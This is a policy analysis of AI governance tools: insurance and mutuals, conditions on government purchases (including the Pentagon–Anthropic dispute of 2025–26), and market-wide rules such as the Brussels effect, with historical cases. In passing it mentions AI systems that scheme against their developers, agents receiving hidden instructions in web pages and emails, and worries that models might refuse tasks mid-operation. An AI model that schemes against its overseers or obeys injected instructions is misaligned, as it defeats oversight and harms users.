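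The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 showed nuclear operators that an accident at one company's plant could hurt them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives learn the grades in front of their peers. The Substack writer aashishreddy thinks INPO arose partly because one operator's negligence could now cost the others money.

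Two insurers add to the pressure. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers harm to the public and sends its own engineers to plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a non-profit mutual owned by its customers, covers damage to the plants and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs the operator money even if there is no accident.

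According to Trout, serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold. Insurance accounts for only part of the drop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and it can shut down a plant that ignores INPO's advice. The pool is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times the pool's $16 billion.

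Most reactor owners in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling each other about their mistakes. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, which would make an AI version of INPO harder to run.

#### Cyber insurance

Companies have bought insurance against hacking since the late 1990s. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a reliable way to check customers' security.

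Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires that customers filled in once a year. Hackers kept changing their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. After a breach, insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This kept the customer from learning what had gone wrong.

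Insurers can be profitable without making anyone safer. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums that year, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. They had protected themselves with exclusions, caps on payouts, and prices based on a customer's size and industry.

Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised prices. They also began to agree on basic precautions to require, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Some now scan customers' systems continuously. Insurers could have demanded these precautions years earlier, but had little reason to while claims were low.

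### The AI market in 2026

AI insurers are at the start of a similar process. Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so they generally cover it by default. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, began offering insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS.

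Insurers have some good reasons to withdraw. They have few records of AI losses, they can't see how customers use the models, and they don't know how large a loss could be. Thousands of customers may also depend on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they abruptly cut back terrorism cover. Building projects stalled because lenders required that cover, and the US government had to intervene. Trout warns that an AI catastrophe could make insurers cut back AI cover in the same way.

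A few specialists do sell AI insurance. In June 2026 CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. Munich Re ran its own tests on an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. But none of these products pays out more than about $25–50 million per customer.

Frontier developers have more cover than that, but not much for their size. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A hospital or bank may stop using an AI system it cannot insure, but a developer with billions of dollars can keep training models without insurance. The exclusions of 2026 will therefore probably slow the use of AI more than they reduce the risk from frontier training.

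CSIS made four proposals in September 2026:

- A national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that pilots use to report near misses.
- Talks between state and federal officials before the new exclusions become standard.
- A federal backstop for AI catastrophes, similar to Price-Anderson, which Congress would design now but hold in reserve.
- Licences for independent organisations that check companies' AI safety claims, so that insurers have something to base prices on.

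One country can do all of this alone, which puts it at level 2 on the agreement scale. The database looks most useful, because the other proposals depend on loss data. But CSIS mainly wants American businesses to adopt AI faster. Cheap, widely available insurance would serve that aim even if it did little about loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to relying on independent checkers because they lose nothing if they approve an unsafe product. It favors compulsory liability insurance because insurers do lose money in that case. The cyber insurance market suggests that this works only if the insurer could lose enough to make checking worthwhile.

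### Can insurers price AI safety?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that requiring insurance would make AI companies more careful. They expect that insurers will be unable to tell a careful company from a careless one, as happened with insurance against hacking, and so will not reward care. Judging AI companies is hard because the technology changes quickly and most of the experts work for the developers.

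Trout accepts that this is a serious problem and makes four replies:

- Insurers can test AI systems directly. Testers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant.
- Insurers can require precautions without pricing them exactly. They might insist that an AI agent have defences against hidden instructions in the web pages and emails it reads.
- Crude prices still help. If premiums rise with a company's size and the scale of its AI use, companies have a reason to expand less recklessly.
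- Insurers price even very uncertain risks fairly well once they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, which Trout says was roughly right. The latest government report at the time said one in 20,000.

Life insurers had modelled pandemics before COVID-19 and coped fairly well, while property and cyber insurers had not considered their exposure and lost heavily. A regulator could therefore make insurers work through AI disaster scenarios in advance.

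The other replies are strongest for ordinary failures. Testing works well for a customer-service agent that makes false promises, because the insurer can run thousands of conversations and count the errors. Trout also expects AI risk to involve fewer opponents who, like hackers, adapt to get past defences, but makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their developers. That exception covers some of the loss-of-control cases that people fear most. If premiums depend only on size, a careful frontier developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

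Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about what insurers will do if left alone. Trout largely agrees, and wants governments to intervene for that reason.

### An insurer owned by its customers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposed that frontier developers form a mutual. Members would pay premiums based on their risk and scale, and the mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, and all three authors have a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance.

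A mutual has some advantages over an ordinary insurer. Its members already employ most of the relevant experts, and each has a reason to watch the others. The oldest American mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged members to build in brick and helped to improve firefighting equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. US law also exempts insurance from much of antitrust law, though not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could set common standards but not arbitrarily shut out a rival.

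Money remains a problem. If five developers each pledged $20 billion, the mutual would have $100 billion to lose. The $200 million precaution from the earlier example would save it about $50 million a year, which is ten times as much as it would save an insurer with $10 billion at stake. This is still too little to justify the precaution on financial grounds. There are several ideas for raising the sum:

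- Shared liability. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers pay whatever damages a bankrupt rival could not. Developers might then form a mutual without being told to, as many large American law firms have.
- Catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that investors know far less than developers about the risk, which makes such bonds hard to price.
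- Government reinsurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal cover for the worst disasters. The last layer could bring back moral hazard unless developers pay a fair price for it.

Nuclear operators could spread the cost of an accident across 95 reactors. A pool of five AI developers would split it far fewer ways, and they use similar training methods, so a flaw in one member's model may be in the others' too.

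A voluntary mutual is level 3 to adopt, because most of the leading developers have to join, and rivals have so far shown little sign of wanting to inspect each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* proposes a fallback that needs only one government. It would require the few largest developers to carry a large amount of catastrophe-only insurance, and bar them from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft already have captives, which provide no independent check.

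A mandate can protect people in the country that adopts it, so its "to work" score for that purpose is 2. It protects them much less from a catastrophe that starts abroad. For example, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the United States does not need American insurance.

### Signs of failure

A government that makes insurance compulsory can usually tell within a few years whether it is affecting safety. These are bad signs:

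- Flat premiums. Companies of the same size pay the same price, whatever their safety tests show.
- No inspections. The insurer relies on forms that customers fill in. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection, so an AI insurer that spends almost nothing probably isn't looking hard.
- Exclusions in place of conditions. The policy leaves out the most dangerous uses instead of saying which precautions would make them insurable.
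- Low limits. The insurer could lose so little that strictness is not worth the trouble.
- Harmless refusals. Companies that lose their cover carry on as before, like the owners of condemned British boilers.
- Secrecy after accidents. Lawyers control the investigation, and the engineers who could fix the fault never see the findings.
- Profits without progress. Insurers pay out a small share of their premiums while the number of serious incidents keeps rising.

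## Attaching conditions to public purchases and research grants

A public agency that buys AI can demand precautions as a condition of purchase, without waiting for an insurer or a new law. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. Agencies that fund research can attach conditions to their grants in the same way.

### How buyers and funders set terms

Buyers have four main methods:

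- Specification: the buyer states what the product must do before companies bid.
- Contract clause: the seller promises something for the life of the contract, such as reporting incidents or not training its models on the buyer's data.
- Audit: the buyer or an outside assessor checks the product and the seller. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
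- Exclusion: the buyer refuses to deal with a company, for a time or permanently.

A research funder can likewise forbid certain experiments, require a safety committee at each university, and withdraw money from scientists who break the rules.

A government can attach conditions to its purchases without anyone else's consent, because it has much the same freedom as any other customer to choose its suppliers. American courts let states favour or refuse suppliers in ways that the states could not impose on private trade by law. In 2000, however, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders who did business in Myanmar, because it conflicted with sanctions set by Congress. In 2013 the Court held that the federal government could not require health charities to declare their opposition to prostitution as a condition of receiving AIDS grants. A government can therefore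 control how a recipient uses public money more easily than what the recipient says or does elsewhere.

### When a seller would rather walk away

A seller that cares only about profit accepts a buyer's condition if its yearly profit from that buyer is greater than the yearly cost of complying. This means *bmR* > *C*, where *R* is the seller's yearly revenue, *b* is the buyer's share of that revenue, *m* is the profit on each dollar of sales to the buyer, and *C* is the yearly cost of complying, including the profit lost if other customers leave.

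Anthropic is a good test case because its federal contract is public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year on average. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic's largest customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, in the year to September 2026, so its total revenue was about $35 billion. The Pentagon agreement would therefore provide at most about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

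Suppose half of each dollar is profit, roughly the share of revenue Anthropic had left after compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026. The agreement is then worth $50 million a year to the company. The table uses illustrative costs to show how much a buyer would have to spend to make several conditions worth accepting.

| Condition | Yearly cost to the seller | Purchases needed per year | Share of revenue |
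| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and reports for one government version | $10 million | $20 million | 0.06% |
| Outside audits of every frontier model | $50 million | $100 million | 0.3% |
| A large new safety programme | $350 million | $700 million | 2% |
| A delay that loses a tenth of the year's sales | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | 10% |

The Pentagon's agreement could just about cover the cost of audits. Even if the whole federal government spent ten times as much, the money could not cover the cost of a delay.

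This leverage has also shrunk quickly. When the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic, the company's revenue was running at around $5 billion a year, and the agreement was worth about 2% of that. NASA's Apollo programme took roughly 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963, so it could set strict standards for the whole young industry. Washington still has that kind of power over some AI companies. Palantir, a software company that builds other firms' models into its military products, got about two-fifths of its 2025 revenue from the US government.

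A seller may also make a separate version for the government. This lowers the cost of complying, so the seller is more likely to agree, but other customers gain nothing from it. Tomei and colleagues describe the function of procurement as "protocolisation", meaning that it turns buyers' requirements into shared standards. Requirements are most likely to become shared standards when making two versions costs more than making one.

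### Airbags, gene splicing and guns

Public buyers and funders have tried to make three other American industries safer in this way.

| | Airbags, 1984–85 | Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Smith & Wesson, 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Ford built about 5,000 cars with driver airbags | Laboratories paused some experiments, then adopted containment rules | Briefly, at one company |
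| Did the condition cause it? | Yes for those cars, but it had little effect on the industry | Partly, since scientists paused before any funder required it | Partly, alongside lawsuits |
| Did harm fall? | Airbags saved many lives, but few of them in these cars | No known illness, though the danger was probably small | No measurable effect |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | No sign of it | A few experiments went abroad | Customers went to rival gun makers |
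| Did others copy it? | Other carmakers followed, mainly because of a federal rule | Britain wrote similar rules, and US companies followed by choice | No other large gun maker signed |

#### Airbags

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped offering them. A decade later, almost no new cars in the United States had airbags. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys vehicles for federal agencies, then ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags.

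Ford sold about two million cars a year in the United States, so the government's order for cars with airbags was roughly a quarter of 1% of its sales, about the same as the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue. Ford accepted because the government was paying for the airbags and asked for no change to any other car. It then offered airbags to ordinary customers as an option costing around $800, and few bought them.

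The GSA's order from Ford probably hastened the spread of airbags a little, though people who favour using government purchases to promote safety sometimes credit it with starting that spread. The order gave Ford manufacturing experience and produced crash records from real drivers. But in July 1984 the Transportation Department had also required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts from the 1987 model year. If the GSA's order had been decisive, Ford should have led the way, but Chrysler became the first American carmaker to make airbags standard on several models, in 1988. Chrysler had no part in the order, and its chairman had long opposed airbags. In 1991 Congress passed a law making front airbags compulsory, which took full effect in the late 1990s. The federal road safety agency estimates that they had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

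#### Gene splicing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. The first could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the second used genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Researchers largely complied, although nobody could force them to. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

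The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, banned some experiments and barred most cultures larger than ten litres. A university that broke them could lose its grants. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco destroyed bacteria carrying a rat insulin gene because they had used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

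Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, but they mostly followed the agency's guidelines anyway. Eli Lilly and Genentech sought the NIH's approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger batches. The companies had good reason to comply, because Congress was considering bills to regulate everybody, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on private laboratories. Their compliance is therefore as much evidence of the effect of a threatened law as of the power of grants.

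The rules did shift some work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene complied with them by taking its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site. Genentech built its gene from chemicals, which the rules treated less strictly, and made human insulin first. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, went abroad to avoid the rules. In 1980 he tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The NIH took away some of his funding, so its grants gave it leverage even over research it had not paid for, in countries where it had no authority.

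Nobody is known to have fallen ill because of a gene-splicing experiment. The NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as evidence accumulated that the work was less dangerous than Berg had feared, so the absence of known illnesses doesn't show that the guidelines prevented much harm.

The US government has since tried attaching similar conditions to other biology research, including a 2024 plan to make federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Grant conditions would reach much less of AI, because frontier developers pay for their own research, whereas the NIH funded a large share of the laboratories that could splice genes in 1976. A funder could set terms for academics who use publicly owned computing power, but few of them train models near the frontier.

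#### Smith & Wesson

In March 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several cities. The company promised to ship locks with its handguns, build locks into new ones, spend 2% of its gun revenue on developing pistols that only the owner could fire, and supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct. In return, the cities dropped their lawsuits against the company, and a group of local governments said they would favor its guns when buying for their police. The lawsuits had put pressure on the company separately from this purchasing preference.

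The National Rifle Association denounced Smith & Wesson, and many gun owners and dealers boycotted it. Its sales reportedly fell by around 40%. To make up for that, police orders would have had to raise the company's remaining sales by about two-thirds, and most police forces were buying from Glock. Smith & Wesson temporarily closed two factories and later laid off workers. In 2001 its British owner sold it for $15 million, having paid $112 million in 1987.

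Rival gun makers declined to sign and gained the customers that the signer lost. Several sued to block the purchasing preference as illegal favouritism. The Bush administration never enforced the agreement. A seller that accepts such conditions can anger its other customers and lose far more in sales than it spends on fitting a lock.

### AI purchasing rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos on AI. They require agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's benefits or safety, before using them, then monitor them and keep a person able to intervene. Contracts must bar sellers from training public models on the government's private data without permission. These are useful protections against ordinary failures, but the memos exempt national security systems.

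In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and in December the budget office told agencies to write this requirement into contracts. This shows how easily a buyer can add conditions about a model's opinions to conditions about its safety. These purchases often involve little money. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, presumably because they valued a foothold in government more than the revenue.

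In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause limits which uses sellers can forbid. In March the General Services Administration proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies.

States also set terms for the AI they buy. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess whether those systems discriminate unlawfully. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told officials to draft certifications in which sellers would explain how they prevent illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. The federal government has mostly left this power alone. When Trump asked aides in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, he exempted states' own purchasing.

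### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, for about two years under a policy that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

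The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract, since the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a use that broke them.

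On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created mainly to keep out foreign saboteurs, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

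#### From 0.3% to everything

The leverage test explains why Hegseth went so far. Losing a contract worth 0.3% of revenue could not hurt Anthropic much, but the company feared that the wider ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". If that meant $3 billion, the ban threatened 30 times as much revenue as losing the contract. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's wording, taken literally, would also have stopped Nvidia, which supplies the military too, from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on.

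Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the drug regulator. But the company kept growing, and its annualised revenue passed $30 billion, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. A court suspended the measures on 26 March, within a month, so this growth doesn't prove that the threat was empty. Anthropic could also afford a fight. It had $131 billion on hand by its October share filing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A start-up that sold mostly to military contractors would probably have had to give in.

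A seller that cared only about profit would have accepted the Pentagon's terms at the start, since deleting two clauses costs almost nothing. Anthropic said that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The test therefore needs to include what a company's staff and founders care about, which outsiders can't easily value in money.

#### Where the case stands

Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts have ruled, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. She also noted that agencies were still seeking Anthropic's help with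 a newer model, Mythos. But she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority called the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. That finding does not fully answer the concern, since a model's training can still lead it to refuse a task.

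Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of systems covered by the surviving designation, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors.

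#### Pushing safeguards down

To lower safeguards, the Pentagon changed the specification, rewrote the contract clause and then excluded the seller that refused. A buyer would use the same methods to get safer products. Lowering safeguards may even be easier than raising them, because adding a precaution costs the seller money, while dropping a usage limit may cost it nothing.

Competition between sellers makes it easier for a buyer to get a model without restrictions than to make the whole frontier more careful, because the first takes only one willing seller and the second requires persuading every leading developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day the ban began. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater".

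A legislature can stop its agencies from doing this by writing the limits into law, so that officials cannot negotiate them away. Other public buyers can also refuse to follow. Newsom's March order lets California assess for itself a company that the federal government has labelled a supply chain risk, and keep buying from it.

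## Setting safety rules for everyone who sells in one market

A government can set conditions for every sale within its borders, whereas a public buyer controls only its own spending. These conditions apply to foreign and domestic companies alike, so they do not put the country's own firms at a disadvantage at home.

In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm whose rival runs safety tests can expect 85 points if it skips them and 59 if it runs them too. Suppose a government bars firms that skip the tests from a market that supplies a share *m* of their winnings. Skipping the tests then brings in 85 × (1 − *m*) points, which is less than 59 once *m* passes about 31%. One large market can therefore make testing the better choice without a treaty. A limit on training inside a country, however, applies only to firms that train there, and they can move the work abroad.

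### How a rule spreads abroad

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union sets rules for much of the world without needing other governments' cooperation. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to do this:

1. Its consumer market is so large that companies can't afford to leave.
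2. It has agencies with the skill and authority to write and enforce rules.
3. Its politicians are willing to make the rules strict.
4. The rules govern something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
5. Companies prefer to follow one rule everywhere rather than make separate versions, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Companies have several reasons to follow EU rules worldwide rather than only in Europe. A global merger can't go ahead in some countries and not in others. Separate production lines may cost too much, or a company may not want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans. Bradford calls this voluntary adoption the de facto Brussels effect, and uses the term de jure Brussels effect for cases where foreign governments copy the rules into law.

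The political scientist David Vogel had described a similar process in 1995 and called it the California effect. As Saikawa (2013) explains it in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, carmakers invested in cleaner technology to keep selling in California. They then pressed their own governments to adopt equally strict standards, because competitors without the technology could otherwise undercut them at home. Bradford thinks this account misses the importance of capable regulators and of regulatory targets that can't move elsewhere.

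### Splitting, delaying or withholding an AI model

For AI, whether the fifth condition holds depends on the rule. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit, a fifth of it in the EU. The table uses illustrative figures to compare the yearly cost of its three possible responses to a new EU rule.

| Condition for selling in the EU | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU | Likely result |
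| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test each frontier model and publish the results | $50 million | $50 million | $2 billion | The tested model sells everywhere |
| Leave certain data out of training | $100 million | $500 million, for a second model | $2 billion | One model for the world |
| Block certain kinds of answer | $400 million | $90 million | $2 billion | A filter for EU users only |
| Wait three months before each release | $1 billion | $200 million | $2 billion | EU users wait, others don't |
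| Train nothing stronger for a year | $3 billion | Impossible | $2 billion | The developer leaves |

Testing and training rules are therefore likely to spread beyond the market that sets them, while developers can easily confine filters and waiting periods to one market. The EU couldn't impose the last rule on this developer, but a market that supplied 40% of the developer's profit could.

Developers have already treated the EU differently. Google had released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries by May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. In 2024 Meta's licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI restored access with an age check and clearer privacy notices.

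Some restrictions are harder to limit to the people they target. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public entirely. A developer can usually tell which country a user is in, but not the user's nationality.

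*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, predicted that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign laws. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* warns that EU lawmakers have become overconfident about this influence.

### Tankers and cars

The United States has twice used its market to change a global industry.

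| | Oil tankers, from 1990 | Car exhausts, from 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Double hulls replaced single hulls over about 20 years | Carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year |
| Did the rule cause it? | Largely, together with the international rule of 1992 | Yes, since carmakers had earlier held the technology back |
| Did harm fall? | Yes, but large spills were already becoming rarer | Yes, new cars became 98–99% cleaner |
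| Did activity move elsewhere? | Old ships kept sailing on other routes | Some owners kept old, dirtier cars for longer |
| Did others copy the rule? | Most shipping nations, within two years | Japan by 1978, Europe in 1992 |

#### Double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required newly ordered tankers to have double hulls to trade in US waters, whatever flag they flew. Single-hulled tankers had to stop trading there on a schedule that ran from 1995 to 2010, with some exceptions until 2015.

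The Act also raised shipowners' liability. For a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit rose from about $14 million to about $114 million, and no limit applied if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. Exxon's clean-up cost about $2 billion. Owners had to prove that they could pay. The main shipping insurers refused to guarantee payment, and Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to most US ports. But new insurers provided the guarantees, and US crude imports rose by about half during the 1990s.

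A tanker may sail for 25 years, and its owner can't know which ports it will visit. Shipowners therefore had good reason to build every new tanker to the American standard. In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar rule for tankers ordered from July 1993. The rule was more lenient on existing ships, many of which could sail until they were 25 or 30. Governments brought the deadlines forward after two ageing single-hulled tankers broke up, the Erika off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002.

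Spills fell, but not only because of the Act. ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, counted an average of about 25 spills of over 700 tonnes a year in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s and three in the 2000s, so the largest drop came before the Act. Tankers in US waters spilled about 5 million gallons in 1990 and about 125,000 in 1995. Few tankers had double hulls by 1995, so that fall must be due more to greater care, perhaps encouraged by the new liability, and to luck, since one accident can account for most of a year's total. Double hulls helped later. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that they cut the average size of a tanker spill by 62%.

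#### Catalytic converters

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years, although no proven technology could do it. Ford warned that it might have to stop making cars in 1975. The government had earlier accused carmakers of conspiring to keep emission controls off the market, according to the law professor Ann Carlson in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, concludes that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions without regulation.

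Five American carmakers asked for more time to meet the 1975 exhaust standards, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document *Applications for Suspension of 1975 Motor Vehicle Exhaust Emission Standards* (1973). The EPA gave them another year but let California set limits that required catalytic converters, which turn most harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Carmakers complied because California was the country's largest car market. Converters don't work with leaded petrol, so the EPA also ordered filling stations to sell unleaded. Lead in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999, according to the EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*.

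Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that carmakers' opposition delayed the full federal exhaust limits until 1980–81. They add that airbag rules from the same period faced equally fierce opposition from the same companies and achieved much less. An earlier study by David Gerard and Lester Lave attributed the difference to who could grant delays. The EPA needed an act of Congress to delay the exhaust limits beyond short extensions, while the road safety agency could postpone its own airbag rule. Lee and colleagues think the greater technical difficulty of airbags may also have mattered. An AI law that lets the regulator move its own deadlines would be open to the same industry pressure.

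For years, carmakers sold one version of their cars to meet California's standard and another in the other 49 states. In the late 1990s they agreed to meet stricter national limits early, partly because the EPA promised to align federal and Californian rules. Companies may therefore accept stricter rules if it means they have only one set to follow.

The rules spread abroad through trade. Japan, a large exporter to the United States, brought equivalent limits into force in 1978. Germany and Britain proposed the American limits for Europe, but France, which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed them. Mercedes used its American experience to offer converters across its European range, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mercedes leads Europe on emission controls*. A 1985 European compromise would have required the most advanced converters only on cars above 2,000 cc, according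 to Hansard (1985). The European Environment Agency estimates that 26% of Germany's petrol cars had converters by 1990, compared with 3% of France's.

Europe adopted comparable limits in 1992, about 17 years after converters first appeared on American cars. Ballor (2023), in *Liberal Environmentalism*, attributes their adoption to pressure from foreign regulators and to European carmakers' wish for a single market with common rules. By 2009, 67 countries had adopted equivalent limits, including China and India. If other countries took 17 years to copy a rule on frontier AI models, the rule would be useless long before then.

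Factory pollution rules seem to spread much less than product rules. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied states' total spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. A rule on how developers train models is like a factory rule unless a government makes compliance a condition of sale.

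California needs federal permission to set its own car emissions limits. Congress recently overturned three of these permissions, and a similar conflict between state and federal governments now affects state AI laws.

### What AI laws now require

Three American states and the EU have laws aimed at frontier developers. The table covers the three whose terms differ most.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
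| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | All general-purpose models sold in the EU; extra duties normally start at 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Document the model and its training data; the largest models also need safety testing, risk reduction and security |
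| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
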